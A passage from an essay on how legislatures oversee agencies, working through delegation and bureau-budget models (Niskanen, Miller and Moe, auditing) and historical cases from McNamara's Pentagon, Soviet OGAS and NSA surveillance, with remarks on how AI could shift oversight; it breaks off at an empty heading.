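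The calculation also assumes that the legislature knows b, but agencies seldom reveal how far their aims differ from those of their overseers. Suppose the legislature thinks there is a four in five chance that b is 0.5 and a one in five chance that it is 2.5. The average of b² is then 1.45. When the agency's variance is 3, the expected loss from delegating is 4.45, so the legislature keeps the decision and accepts a loss of 4. If AI reduces the variance to 1, the expected loss from delegating falls to 2.45, and the legislature delegates. But if b turns out to be 2.5, the loss is 7.25, much more than the 4 the legislature would have lost if the agency had never improved.

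The legislature stays deceived for longer when it cannot see results. An agency that makes small errors reveals its aims faster, because its decisions cluster tightly around its real target. To estimate b to within about half a unit, the legislature needs to observe roughly twelve outcomes when the variance is 3 but only four when it is 1. Better technology can therefore make a wayward agency easier to spot, if the outcomes are visible and reasonably frequent. Public health agencies produce such outcomes every month, but a covert programme may produce none that the full legislature sees, and wars are too rare to give a useful average.

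The political scientists Sean Gailmard and John Patty, in a review that Tai quotes, describe the agent in most of these models as holding information that the leader "would like to extract". If the agency only reports what it knows and leaves the decision to the legislature, some of that information is lost, because an agency with different aims has a reason to slant its report and a sensible legislature discounts it accordingly. Gailmard and Patty also argue, in *Learning While Governing*, that officials take the trouble to become experts only if they expect a say in policy. On that view, a legislature that wants expert officials has to give them some discretion. In the simple model, an agency at a distance of 1.5 gains nothing by cutting its variance from 3 to 2, but gains the whole decision once its variance falls below 1.75. Agencies may therefore be adopting AI partly in the hope of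 more discretion, as well as gaining discretion because they adopted it.

### Why a more efficient bureau can cost more

The best-known theory of how an agency's private knowledge gets it more money comes from the economist William Niskanen. *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (Niskanen, 1968) treats the Defense Department as a "pure" bureau because it receives one budget for everything it produces and doesn't sell its output by the unit. Niskanen assumes that the head of such a bureau wants the largest possible budget, since salary, reputation and power tend to grow with it, and that he must be able to deliver what he promises. His most important assumption is that the bureau can make the legislature an all-or-nothing offer.

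Suppose the first unit of defence is worth 100 to the legislature and each further unit is worth a little less, so that the marginal value of Q units is 100 − Q. Each unit costs 80. A legislature that knew the cost would buy 20 units for 1,600, the point at which the next unit is worth just what it costs. The bureau instead offers 40 units for 3,200. The average value of those units is 80, so together they are worth exactly 3,200 to the legislature, which is just willing to accept. All the money covers real costs, so none of it is wasted in the everyday sense, but the bureau produces twice as much as it should, and the legislature loses the surplus of 200 it would have had at 20 units.

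Suppose a new technology lowers the unit cost from 80 to 60. The efficient output rises from 20 to 40 units, while the bureau's output rises from 40 to 80 and its budget from 3,200 to 4,800. The legislature pays 50% more even though the unit cost has fallen by 25%. The surplus it misses also grows, from 200 to 800.

In this example the budget stops growing once the unit cost falls to 50 and the budget reaches 5,000, because the hundredth unit is worth nothing. Any further saving becomes slack, which Niskanen called "fat". At a unit cost of 40, a fifth of the budget is spare. He warned that an analyst looking for the spare money should expect no help from the bureau, which has no reason to find out its minimum costs, let alone disclose them. He expected a department with many products, such as Defense, to economise on some and let costs rise on others until it had used up the available money.

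A bureau can also increase its budget by persuading the legislature that its output is worth more. If the value of the first unit goes from 100 to 110 while the cost stays at 80, the bureau sells 60 units for 4,800. In this example, raising perceived value by 10% increases the budget as much as cutting cost by 25%. Niskanen therefore expected bureaus to spend a lot of time on promotion and to talk of military "requirement" regardless of price. Raising perceived value may matter more than cutting costs for intelligence agencies, since legislators learn how dangerous the world is partly from those agencies' own assessments.

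If AI lets Pentagon staff draft their reports to Congress far faster, Niskanen would have expected more reports and a request for more money. However, his model depends heavily on the all-or-nothing offer, and he admitted that it was hard to test on a department with no competitor. He suggested comparing such a department with itself over time, which is one reason to look at what happened to agencies that bought computers decades ago.

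### Legislatures that set the terms

The political scientists Gary Miller and Terry Moe objected that Niskanen had neglected the legislature's role. In his model, the legislature announces the most it would pay for each level of output and then lets the bureau choose. Real committees choose for themselves, and *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government* (Miller and Moe 1983) describes two defences they can use. A committee can insist on paying a flat price per unit, and it can make the bureau state its costs first, without revealing how much it is willing to spend.

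A bureau that does not know what the committee would pay does best to state its true costs, because if it exaggerates them it may lose more from selling fewer units than it gains from the higher price. The committee then buys the efficient amount, which in the example is 20 units for 1,600 when the unit cost is 80 and 40 units for 2,400 when it is 60. The table compares these results with Niskanen's and with the case in which the committee pays a flat price but the bureau knows how much the committee would spend.

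| True unit cost | All-or-nothing offer (Niskanen) | Flat price, committee's wishes hidden | Flat price, committee's wishes known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 40 units for 3,200 | 20 units for 1,600 | 20 units for 1,600 |
| 60 | 80 units for 4,800 | 40 units for 2,400 | 40 units for 2,400 |
| 40 | 100 units for 5,000 (1,000 of it slack) | 60 units for 2,400 | 50 units for 2,500 (500 of it slack) |

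Most of the budget reduction comes from the flat price, which halves the budget in the first two rows even when the bureau knows exactly what the committee wants. The committee's secrecy starts to matter in the last row, where the bureau has become very efficient. A bureau with a true cost of 40 then does best to claim a cost of 50, because that brings in 2,500, the most this committee will ever spend at a flat price. The bureau therefore has the most reason to hide its savings when they are large.

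Miller and Moe give the example of Congress's debate over aircraft for close support of ground troops. Congress had a price for each type ($4.6 million for a Harrier jump jet), and the committee could order as many as it liked. This works for things that come in units, but nobody can quote a price per warning of an attack, so intelligence agencies probably fit Niskanen's model better than the agencies that buy aircraft do.

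The defences also fail if the committee doesn't want to use them. When its members want far more of a service than their colleagues do, and the swing voters in the full legislature have typical views, Miller and Moe get the same figures as Niskanen, whichever side reveals its position first. They blame the legislature, since it chooses its committees' members. When they wrote, appropriations committees were known for frugality. A committee full of members with military bases in their districts might behave differently. If most legislators are nearly indifferent to a service, though, they will vote it too little money however enthusiastic the committee is.

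### Audits, patrols and alarms

In Miller and Moe's model, the committee never checks the bureau's figures. Banks (1989), in *Agency Budgets, Cost Information, and Auditing*, adds the option of an audit. Only the agency knows its costs, and it asks for a sum. The legislature can accept, refuse, or pay for an audit and then set the budget equal to the true cost. In a second version, it can make a counteroffer. In both versions, it is sometimes rational for the legislature to leave a suspicious request unaudited. Suppose an agency asks for 4,800, and the committee believes there is a one in four chance that the work really costs 4,000. An audit would save 200 on average, so the committee should order one only if it costs less than 200. An agency can safely pad its request by any amount smaller than the cost of an audit.

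Inexpensive audits change how much freedom a legislature can give an agency, and good auditing can go together with wide discretion. *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2016) studies an agent who knows more than his principal but always wants to go too far. When audits are inexpensive enough, the best rule lets the agent do as he likes up to a threshold. Beyond it, he can ask for an audit, and he gets whatever the audit justifies. Applied to an armed service, that would mean broad freedom over routine spending and audits for anything unusual.

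When audits are expensive, legislators let other people do the checking. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, therefore expected them to prefer "fire alarms", which rely on complaints from outsiders, to "police patrols", in which Congress looks for problems itself and wastes much of its time on conduct that nobody minds. To make fire alarms possible, Congress writes rules that let outsiders see what an agency is planning, comment on it and sue. Outsiders then spend the time and money to find problems, and legislators get the credit for fixing them. A Congress that holds few investigations may therefore have more control than it appears to.

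Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, describe two groups of scholars. One assumed that expert agencies will systematically mislead legislators, so delegating amounts to abdicating. The other pointed to how much oversight Congress does and assumed that it was enough. Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, found that Congress oversees the executive far more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought. But she treats oversight partly as a symbol and a signal, and a hearing that sends a signal need not produce new facts.

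Fire-alarm oversight depends on people who are harmed by an agency, know it and can complain. A person whose calls the NSA has intercepted usually never finds out, and a foreigner has no member of Congress to complain to. The companies that know about a secret programme mostly hold contracts for it, so they will complain if it shrinks but are unlikely to complain that it has grown too large or intrusive. Niskanen counted suppliers among a bureau's main supporters. That leaves the agency's own staff, who risk their careers or prison if they complain. Even scholars have trouble finding out what oversight took place. *Police Patrols vs. Fire Alarms*, a 2004 conference paper on Congress and the CIA under Truman and Eisenhower, had to rely on the papers of dead legislators in archives around the country.

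When outside groups raise no complaints, a legislature has to rely on its own patrols and audits, which are more expensive for a secret agency than for any other. Banks and Weingast (1992), in *The Political Control of Bureaucracies under Asymmetric Information*, combine the two kinds of oversight. Politicians know that an agency can exploit its information, so they design agencies to allow for this, and organised groups that can supply independent information get good service in return. The theory implies that an agency may overstate or understate a public problem when an audit would cost too much, and is less likely to do so when monitoring is inexpensive and interest groups are watching. Whitford (2008), in *A Test of the Political Control of Bureaucracies Under Asymmetric Information*, found evidence for the theory in how state environmental agencies rated the importance of various hazardous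 waste problems.

This evidence supports the theory, but it comes from agencies that neighbours, journalists and environmental groups can scrutinise. Estimating the danger from a foreign army is a similar task to estimating the danger from a waste site, but far fewer outsiders can say when the estimate is wrong. If the theory also holds for security agencies, the distortion there should be larger, though nobody seems to have measured it.

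### What AI could change in these models

AI could help most by making audits cheaper. Niskanen thought that working out a bureau's minimum costs would create an "extraordinary demand for analysis", because analysts have to reconstruct how the bureau works from detailed figures. Current models are good at reading contracts, timesheets and invoices in bulk. If checking the 4,800 request cost 50 instead of 300, the committee would order the audit, and the agency, expecting it, would have less reason to pad its request. However, Congress may not be equipped to do this today.

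Even when AI makes auditing easier, agencies can make it harder again. An office that drafts its reports with AI can write many more of them, which gives auditors more to check. The agency also controls the records, so an auditor's model that works only from the agency's own summaries will repeat any slant in them. The legislature may then believe it has learned more about the agency when it has only read the agency's view more quickly. If the agency and the auditor use the same model, they may also make the same mistakes.

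Miller and Moe's defences look more fragile. Anyone with time to study a committee's hearings, votes, letters and past budgets can guess its wishes without much difficulty, and AI makes that study much faster. That would move an agency from the third column of the table to the fourth. The agency could also write a detailed and plausible cost justification for every line of its request, tailored to the member reading it. The crude flat price protects the committee because it ignores such justifications. A committee that replaced it with something more sophisticated could face Niskanen's all-or-nothing budget again. Miller and Moe similarly complained that the budget planning reforms of their day made politicians spell out their goals, which revealed how much the bureaucracy could ask for. AI tools that invite legislators to specify exactly what they want from a programme would carry the same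 risk. Committees can also use AI to study agencies' habits, including their past requests and final costs.

AI might also make b easier to see. A commander's priorities are mostly in his head, but someone has to write down the instructions for an automated system, and an inspector who can read them does not have to wait and infer the priorities from a dozen outcomes. The inspector can read only what is written, though, and a model may follow its instructions in ways that its users did not intend and cannot explain.

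The biggest change for secret programmes would be automatic reporting that doesn't depend on a person speaking up. Software could flag events such as a search on an American citizen or spending above a threshold, and send the flags straight to an inspector general or a cleared committee, much as O'Keefe and colleagues suggest for other government systems. The agency must not be able to edit the flags or switch them off. At the Pentagon, that would probably require a change in the law, because the defence secretary can halt the inspector general's inquiries.

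## What happened when governments bought computers

Niskanen proposed testing his theory by comparing a department with itself over time. Government purchases of computers allow that comparison because they began in the 1950s and scholars later studied who had gained. The best measurements come from American city halls.

### Reinforcement politics in 42 cities

The Urban Information Systems project, or URBIS, ran at the University of California, Irvine, from 1973 to 1978. Its researchers sent questionnaires to every American city with more than 50,000 people and every county with more than 100,000, 713 governments in all, and about three-quarters replied (Kraemer and King, 1977, *An Analytical Overview of Urban Information Systems in the United States*). They then chose about 40 cities to visit. The project's best-known book is *Computers and politics* (1982), by Danziger, Dutton, Kling and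 Kraemer. Kraemer and Dutton had already published results for 42 cities in *The interests served by technological reform* (1979).

All 42 cities had computers, but some had much more advanced systems than others. Usually two investigators spent about three person-weeks in each city. They recorded whether each type of official used computer data for a given task generally, only in exceptional cases, or never. They also wrote a history of computing in the city and judged from it whether each official's influence had grown, shrunk or stayed the same.

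Scholars had made conflicting predictions about who would gain power. Some expected professional managers to gain, because computers would help them monitor subordinates and support their advice to politicians. Others expected planners to gain because they understood the machines, or elected officials because they had formal control. Some thought everyone would share the gains. Kraemer and Dutton added a possibility they called "reinforcement politics", in which the people who already run an organisation decide what its computers are used for, so computing strengthens their position.

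Computing had changed at least one official's influence in about 80% of the cities, but the changes were mostly small. Planners and managers had each gained influence in about 27% of cities, mayors in 19% and department heads in 18%. Kraemer and Dutton thought the changes were small partly because officials used the machines so little. Any given type of official routinely consulted data banks about the city's people and economy in only about a tenth of cities. Officials made more use of data on the government's own operations, and managers in about half the cities routinely used them to monitor departments and document their positions.

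One official's gains in influence did not predict another's, which counts against the idea that everyone gained together. The form of government was a better predictor of who gained. Influence tended to shift to the mayor in cities with a strong mayor, and to the manager in cities where an elected council hires a professional manager. In large cities, where departments already had more autonomy, it moved from the top manager toward the departments and planners.

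City councils don't fit the pattern well. They lost influence in 20% of cities and gained it in only 5%, although many could hire and fire the manager. A council is a city's closest equivalent to a congressional committee, so this may be the most relevant result for national governments. Council members reported using computers almost as much as managers did for planning (41 against 42 on the researchers' scale) and a little less for management (39 against 46), but they seem to have lacked control over the systems. Where mayors and councils had a say in computing decisions, managers were less likely to gain influence.

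The ratings are judgements, made on a single visit, about changes that took years. They show that councils were behind in 1976, but not how long anyone took to catch up. Kraemer and Dutton also studied power only within each city government, and warned that their results were only suggestive about its relations with other organisations or the public.

### McNamara's analysts

When Robert McNamara, briefly the president of Ford, became defense secretary in January 1961, President Kennedy wanted him to take planning and budgeting away from the military. Until then the Army, Navy and Air Force had largely drawn up their own budgets within an overall limit. McNamara could change this without a new law. Congress had already strengthened the secretary's position in the Defense Reorganization Act of 1958, and he recognized how he could use it, according to *The History of the Office of the Secretary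 of Defense, 1947–1961*.

His main tool was programme budgeting. The old budget listed what each service spent on items such as pay, construction and weapons. The new one grouped forces by purpose, so the Air Force's bombers and the Navy's Polaris missile submarines both appeared under strategic forces, and analysts could compare how many targets each could destroy per dollar. It also projected costs several years ahead, which made it harder for a service to win approval for an expensive weapon by asking for a small first payment.

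The Systems Analysis office made such comparisons under Alain Enthoven, an economist who had joined the Pentagon from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. According to the interview in Enthoven's *Oral History Transcript* (1968), his work at RAND had been for the Air Force, so the Air Force had helped to train the man who now scrutinised its requests. He took charge of systems analysis in 1961 and became an assistant secretary in July 1965. The office was small, with about 200 analysts, according to *How McNamara’s top-down structure was flipped, but equally insidious forces prevailed* (2020), a critical post on the defence procurement blog Acquisition Talk, which also says they had little or no military experience.

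The services disliked the new system from the beginning. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, thought his weapons did not fit neatly into functional categories and that the framework would destroy the Navy's flexible way of planning. The services' budget officials also felt the secretary's office was questioning their objectivity, according to the Pentagon's official history, quoted in Acquisition Talk's *How Robert McNamara forced a policy of “program birth control”* (2020).

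Computers were only one part of this change, and the services had them too, along with most of the raw data on what weapons cost and how they performed. The secretary's office gained power because it decided which categories the services had to use and what counted as a good reason to buy something. Robert Art, who wrote *The TFX Decision*, argued that McNamara no longer had to rely on what officers and career officials knew from experience, because he demanded a kind of analysis that only his own small staff could do. Acquisition Talk's *The false efficiency of systems analysis* (2021) quotes Art but treats the resulting efficiency as an illusion. Meyers and Wong's *In Defense of Defense Analysis* is more sympathetic, but agrees that McNamara deliberately used the budget system to move power from the services to his office.

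Some people inside the services also benefited. According to Time's *Too Little McNamara?*, a review of a book Enthoven wrote with a colleague, the Army officers who thought of moving troops by helicopter got a cool reception from their superiors until McNamara's office encouraged them.

### One aircraft for two services

The TFX, a fighter-bomber that became the F-111, shows how a decision worked in practice. In 1961 the Air Force wanted an aircraft that could fly long distances and then attack at very low level, faster than sound. The Navy wanted one that could circle near an aircraft carrier for hours and shoot down bombers from far away. In February McNamara told both services to study a single design. They replied that one aircraft could not do both jobs, and in September he ordered them to share one anyway, expecting to save about $1 billion.

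Six companies submitted designs that December. The services' evaluators narrowed the field to Boeing and General Dynamics, which then revised their designs three times. After the last round, the evaluators and the senior officers of both services preferred Boeing, which offered better performance at a lower price. In November 1962 McNamara chose General Dynamics. He thought that either aircraft would be good enough, that Boeing's cost estimates were unrealistic, and that the Air Force and Navy versions of the General Dynamics design shared more parts.

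A Senate subcommittee under John McClellan held hearings on McNamara's choice for much of 1963 and found little written analysis behind his judgement about costs. That weakens the claim that he prevailed over the services through better analysis. He won because he had the legal right to choose, and because arguing in terms of cost-effectiveness let him justify overruling the experts without knowing more about aircraft than they did.

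The Navy got out of the joint F-111 program in 1968 by bypassing Defense Secretary Robert McNamara. Admirals told Congress that the Navy's version had become too heavy for carriers, and Congress refused to pay for it. The Navy developed the F-14 instead, while the Air Force kept its F-111s into the 1990s. Getting out took the Navy seven years and required the help of Congress, an outside body that controlled the money.

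By then the secretary's office had made its influence routine. *Country Policy Planning and Program Budgeting Memoranda, 1968* (1968) outlines the steps. Staff discussed a subject with the services and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Systems Analysis office held a seminar, and a draft went through the office's head to the secretary. Only after that did the services and the Joint Chiefs receive a draft to comment on. The secretary then saw a marked-up copy with a summary, and decided. Because the analysts wrote the first draft, they had the most influence over which alternatives it included.

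### How the others caught up

Officers could do this kind of analysis too. Harold Brown, the Pentagon's research director, asked Glenn Kent, an Air Force brigadier general, to analyse every programme for limiting damage from a nuclear attack, and a rivalry developed between Brown's office and Systems Analysis (Kent, in *Thinking About America’s Defense*). Kent found that beyond a certain point the Soviet Union could cancel out American defences for less than those defences cost to build. McNamara used that result to argue against a large missile defence.

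The services began building their own analysis offices. In 1966, five years after McNamara arrived, the Navy put Rear Admiral Elmo Zumwalt in charge of a new systems analysis division, and in 1968 Kent took over the Air Force's studies office. But the services got back the first draft of their budgets because of a decision by Melvin Laird, one of McNamara's successors, not because of these offices. In the early 1970s Laird gave them spending limits and broad guidance and let them write their own budgets for his staff to review. Brookings' *Financing the fight* (2021) suggests that this probably saved the system, since many secretaries would not have wanted to make most budget decisions themselves.

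Arguments continued even when every side had analysts. Earlier work had concluded that the Pentagon's use of quantitative methods led to serious shortcomings. In a RAND report for the Pentagon's research agency, a former RAND researcher set out to explain why the quality was poor. He blamed the struggle for resources, which he compared to "guerrilla warfare", and counted parts of Congress among the combatants.

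Civilian agencies tried to copy the system much sooner than Congress did. President Johnson ordered most of them to adopt programme budgeting in August 1965, so the adoption gap with the Pentagon had formally closed within four years. But few civilian agencies had the analysts or data for it, and the president's budget office dropped the requirement in 1971.

Congress took longer to get experts of its own. It created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972, partly because members had relied on the administration's experts in debates over missile defence and a supersonic airliner. In 1974 it created the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), in a law that also restricted the president's ability to withhold money Congress had appropriated. President Nixon had been withholding such money on a large scale, and Congress depended on his budget office for its figures. The OTA opened in 1974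 and the CBO in 1975, 13 and 14 years after McNamara started, and the CBO soon had a defence division. Neither office was created simply in response to McNamara's analysts.

The 1974 law also gives the CBO's director the right to obtain data and estimates directly from executive agencies, unless disclosing them would break the law. Without that right, the new analysts would have had to check the Pentagon's conclusions using only the figures the Pentagon chose to publish.

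The OTA's best-known challenge to the Pentagon came in 1984, when a paper that the physicist Ashton Carter wrote for the office dismissed the prospect of a near-perfect missile defence in space. The Pentagon asked the OTA to withdraw the paper, but the OTA refused. Congress closed the OTA in 1995 to save roughly $20 million a year. The CBO survived, probably because Congress needs its cost estimates to pass a budget but could do without any particular report on technology.

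### The Soviet network that rival ministries blocked

The Soviet military had a long lead in computing. Early machines were used for work such as designing missile defences, and specialists built military control systems while officials still publicly condemned cybernetics, the study of control and communication (Nautilus' *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union*). From the late 1950s, several branches of the defence industry developed their own computers for the army, air force, navy and missile forces, according to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum.

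In 1959 Anatoly Kitov, a colonel who ran the Defence Ministry's computer centre, proposed sharing this capacity. He wanted the military to build a national network of computer centres that would work on economic problems in peacetime and switch to military tasks in wartime. Officers did not want to mix military and civilian functions (Gerovitch, in *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union*). Kitov had also sent the party leadership sharp criticism of the ministry's record on computers. The party expelled him, and he lost his post.

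Viktor Glushkov, a mathematician who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, then designed a civilian version. Alexei Kosygin, the first deputy prime minister, commissioned it in November 1962. Glushkov's plan was to connect about 100 large computing centres in the main cities to some 20,000 smaller ones in factories and offices, and to let authorised officials look up data from anywhere in the country. It later became known as OGAS, from the Russian name for a nationwide automated management system. Glushkov estimated that it would cost 20 billion rubles over 15 years and bring in at least 100 billion.

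He needed the agreement of the people who controlled the data. Factories reported to their ministries, and the Central Statistical Department and Gosplan, the state planning agency, worked with the figures they received. Soviet departments hid information from one another as thoroughly as the state hid it from the public, according to *Secret Leviathan*, a history of Soviet secrecy. A factory that understated its capacity got an easier production target, so its managers and ministry had little reason to want the central government to see its records.

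Glushkov described what followed in recollections he dictated in January 1982, weeks before he died. A government commission removed the economic part of the plan and left only the network. In late 1964 the government gave the project to the Central Statistical Department, whose head was one of the project's strongest opponents, and the department spent two years reworking it. Gosplan then took over. By 1968 it had achieved nothing, and it proposed that each ministry build its own system, to be connected to the others later.

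The Politburo, the party's top body, discussed a revised plan in autumn 1970, while Leonid Brezhnev and Kosygin were both away. Glushkov wanted a powerful new state committee to run the system. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, replied that he had seen a computer on a poultry farm play music when a hen laid an egg, and suggested automating all the poultry farms first. The Politburo approved the computing centres but rejected the committee and the economic models. Two years later, Glushkov learned that Garbuzov had warned Kosygin the party would use the committee to check his economic decisions.

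This account comes from the losing side, and it includes a theory that the CIA had turned Soviet leaders against computers. The plan might well have failed even with everyone's support. Glushkov himself told Kosygin that it was more complicated than the space and nuclear programmes combined, and a faster network would not have stopped factories from reporting false figures. But historians also treat the dispute as largely political. Gerovitch's *InterNyet* (2008) examines how seemingly technical proposals affected the relationship between information and power. Peters, in *How Not to Network a Nation*, attributes the failure of every attempt between 1959 and 1989 to competition among self-interested institutions.

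The Soviet ministries kept control of their data, and the civilian economy never got its network, so the gap with the military lasted three decades. Nobody seems to have shown that being ahead gave the armed forces any new say over civilian policy. They did refuse to share their computers, but after 1962 civilian officials were mostly responsible for keeping the civilian side behind. Kraemer and Dutton would probably have recognised the pattern, since they cited an earlier study of Soviet computing by Hoffman, who expected the new technology to serve the leadership's existing goals and leave the political system much as it was.

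### What carries over to AI

Controlling the records mattered more than having the technology. The armed services had computers in 1961 and still lost power, and city councils lost influence despite using computer data almost as much as managers did. Congressional staff would probably gain little from having the same chatbots as the Pentagon unless they also got the Pentagon's data, as the CBO partly did in 1974.

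Reinforcement politics also implies that who gains power depends on who was already in charge. In Washington that may be the White House more than the generals, which fits the White House's decisions about the NSA's access to Mythos. The URBIS results probably understate how large the effect could be, because city officials in 1976 made little use of their computers. About half a million Pentagon staff already seem to use AI almost every day, but most use it for drafting, while the managers in the URBIS cities gained power by monitoring their departments. A closer parallel would be a defence secretary who used AI to read every report his commanders wrote.

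McNamara's analysts had an advantage because few other people could do their kind of work, and the services needed years to hire their own. An overseer today can get much of that skill by buying access to a model, so it could catch up much faster than Congress did in the 1970s. It will need to, because GenAI.mil reached a million users in two months, while Congress took more than a decade to create its two offices. But agencies can buy the same skill, so a committee could end up with two persuasive analyses that disagree and no better idea of which is right.

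Congress could also question the people who made decisions under McNamara's system. McClellan's subcommittee found few documents, but it could ask the secretary why he had overruled his officers. None of these older cases involved a computer that chose a target or took an action itself, so they are poor guides to systems that do.

The Soviet case is probably least relevant to ordinary office AI, because an American agency can buy a chatbot without asking its rivals, whereas Glushkov needed every ministry to join one network. It is more relevant to tools that work across institutions. If Congress wanted direct access to the Pentagon's logs, it would, like Glushkov, be asking officials to open their records to someone who could use them to challenge their decisions. But Congress can also pass a law or withhold money until the officials agree, which Glushkov could not do.

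## Signals intelligence and the slow growth of outside control in the United States

President Truman set up the NSA by secret directive in 1952. Congress could have demanded the agency's records at any time after that, but it made no serious attempt until 1975. The NSA's technical lead over its overseers is much older than the Pentagon's lead in AI, and declassified documents now show what the agency was doing, what it told outsiders, and how long they took to find out the rest.

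### Telegrams, from microfilm to magnetic tape

During the Second World War, American military censors could see every international telegram. The Army wanted to keep some of that access after the war, and in August 1945 it sent two representatives to New York to ask the telegraph companies for foreign governments' messages. The Church Committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*, a 1976 staff report from Senator Frank Church's investigation, reconstructs the negotiations from Army letters. An ITT official refused outright. The Army representatives got Western Union's consent, then returned to ITT and suggested that it would not want to be the only company holding out. ITT's president gave in, and RCA also agreed.

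The companies' lawyers had all advised against taking part, so the executives wanted the attorney general to protect them from prosecution. In 1947 Defense Secretary James Forrestal assured ITT and RCA that they would not be prosecuted, but warned that he could not bind his successors. In June 1948 his office tried to have the law changed. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved an amendment in closed session, but the Defense Department did not want a debate on the Senate floor, and the bill went no further. The chairmen of both judiciary committees knew something of the arrangement 27 years before Congress investigated it.

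The NSA inherited the programme, code-named SHAMROCK, in 1952. Staff sorted microfilm and punched paper tape by hand, and several witnesses thought there was too much material for anyone to pick out messages by their content. RCA then moved to magnetic tape, and by 1964 the NSA could run RCA's telegrams through a computer and select those that matched its search terms, which could include the names of American citizens. It did the same with ITT's tapes from about 1965. Couriers copied each day's tapes and returned them the same day. From 1966 they did the copying in a Manhattan office that the CIA had rented while posing as a television tape company. By the early 1970s NSA analysts were reviewing about 150,000 telegrams a month.

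Computers let the NSA search for Americans by name, under an unwritten 1945 agreement that was supposed to cover foreign governments. Nobody outside the agency reviewed this change. The companies apparently assumed that the government kept only foreign messages, and they never asked. Inside the agency, the director, his deputy and one manager were responsible. Louis Tordella, deputy director from 1958 to 1974, knew of no president after Truman who had heard of the programme.

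### Watch lists

Other agencies supplied most of the names on the NSA's "watch lists". Since the early 1960s the lists had included some Americans, mainly people who dealt with Cuba or might threaten the president. In October 1967 the Army asked the NSA for evidence that foreign governments were directing American peace and "Black Power" groups. Over the next six years about 1,200 Americans appeared on the resulting list, and the FBI submitted about 950 of them. At its height in early 1973 the NSA was watching for 600 Americans and 6,000 foreigners.

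The NSA sent other agencies about 2,000 reports based on these names, roughly a tenth of them from messages between two Americans. The committee found no evidence of significant foreign support for the protest movements or control over them. General Lew Allen, the NSA's director, maintained that its monitoring had prevented a major terrorist act in the United States.

A separate list concerned drugs. The federal narcotics bureau believed that dealers were using public telephones in New York to call South America but thought it could not legally tap the booths, so it asked the NSA to listen to the international circuits, which carried calls from cities across the country. The bureau supplied 450 American names, and the NSA produced about 1,900 reports. The NSA stopped in June 1973, a few months after the CIA's general counsel had questioned whether his agency's part in the project was legal,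 and destroyed its records of the project by early September.

In 1969 the NSA gave the main watch list a charter and a code name, MINARET. The charter required staff to keep the NSA's name and serial numbers off the reports. The committee noted that these rules were stricter than those for the agency's most sensitive foreign intelligence, and concluded that this was because Americans were involved.

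A court ruling helped end MINARET, although the judges did not know about the program. In 1972 the Supreme Court decided in the Keith case that the government needs a warrant to wiretap domestic groups. The next year, while preparing a criminal prosecution, Justice Department officials discovered that the NSA had intercepted some of the defendants' messages. The government dropped the case rather than describe the watch list to a judge. In October 1973 Attorney General Elliot Richardson told the NSA that the list was of questionable legality, and the agency ended it. But the executive branch had made this decision itself, and the committee pointed out that it could order the NSA to start again at any time.

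### The Senate investigation and the 1978 law

The Senate assigned L. Britt Snider, a 30-year-old lawyer who knew little about foreign intelligence, and one colleague to investigate the NSA. Snider recalls in *Unlucky SHAMROCK* that people considered the agency the most secretive of them all. His committee got its first hint of the telegram programme in May 1975, from the papers of a presidential commission on the CIA. The NSA did not confirm the programme in June, and in July it offered to brief only Church and the committee's vice-chairman. It gave the committee its first detailed account in early September, after newspapers had published parts of the story.

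The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities* (1975) records the first public hearing on the NSA, in October 1975, which Church opened by remarking that most Americans did not know the agency's name. In November, he read the SHAMROCK findings into the public record over the executive branch's objections. In March 1976, as the final report was going to press, the Defense Department announced that the NSA had "discovered" a SHAMROCK file, which a lower-level employee had been keeping. Nine more documents turned up in the National Archives in April. The committee had believed its investigation complete, and it had no way of knowing what other records the agency had lost.

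The NSA's general counsel told the committee that no statute controlled or limited the agency's signals intelligence. The committee concluded that "space age technology has outpaced the law" and asked Congress for a legal charter. Congress never passed a full charter, but in October 1978, 33 years after SHAMROCK began, it passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which created the surveillance court. Officials who deliberately bypassed the court could go to prison, and the attorney general had to report to the intelligence committees twice a year.

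The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act defined surveillance partly by technology. It covered wiretaps on cables inside the United States when one of the parties was in the country. It did not cover collection abroad, or most international calls carried by radio or satellite unless the NSA was targeting a particular American in the country. Officials later argued that the move from satellites to fibre-optic cables had brought under the act foreign intelligence collection that Congress had meant to exempt. Critics disputed how much traffic this had affected, but when a law depends on how messages travel, changes in technology can make it stricter or looser without a vote in Congress.

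### The 2001 programme

On 4 October 2001, three weeks after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to conduct surveillance without the court's approval. The agency could intercept calls and emails between the United States and other countries if it had reason to link one party to terrorism. It also began to collect records of phone calls and internet messages in bulk. Bush renewed the authorisation roughly every 45 days.

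For the first few months no judge knew about the programme. From early 2002 the surveillance court's presiding judge knew, but its other members did not. The White House briefed a few leaders in Congress but barred them from discussing the programme with their staff. After a briefing in July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not evaluate what he had heard. He kept a sealed copy of the letter. His committee had staff who could have helped him, but he was not allowed to consult them.

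Lawyers inside the executive branch had more effect. In March 2004 the Justice Department's leaders refused to certify part of the programme as lawful, and several of them prepared to resign. Bush suspended the bulk collection of internet records. The government then asked the surveillance court to authorise the collection, and the court did so in July 2004, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *FISA Docket PR-TT* recounts. The NSA went on to collect more than the court had allowed, and the internet programme ended in 2011.

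The New York Times revealed the warrantless interception on 16 December 2005, after holding the story for about a year at the administration's request. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court began overseeing the collection of phone records in May 2006 and the interception of calls and emails in January 2007. When a judge narrowed what the NSA could collect, the administration went to Congress, which passed a temporary law in August 2007 and a lasting one, containing the new Section 702, in July 2008.

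Section 702 legalised much of the surveillance the NSA had been conducting through American companies, with the court reviewing only the NSA's general procedures. Congress also gave the companies that had helped immunity from lawsuits, a protection the telegraph executives had wanted in 1945.

### The alert list

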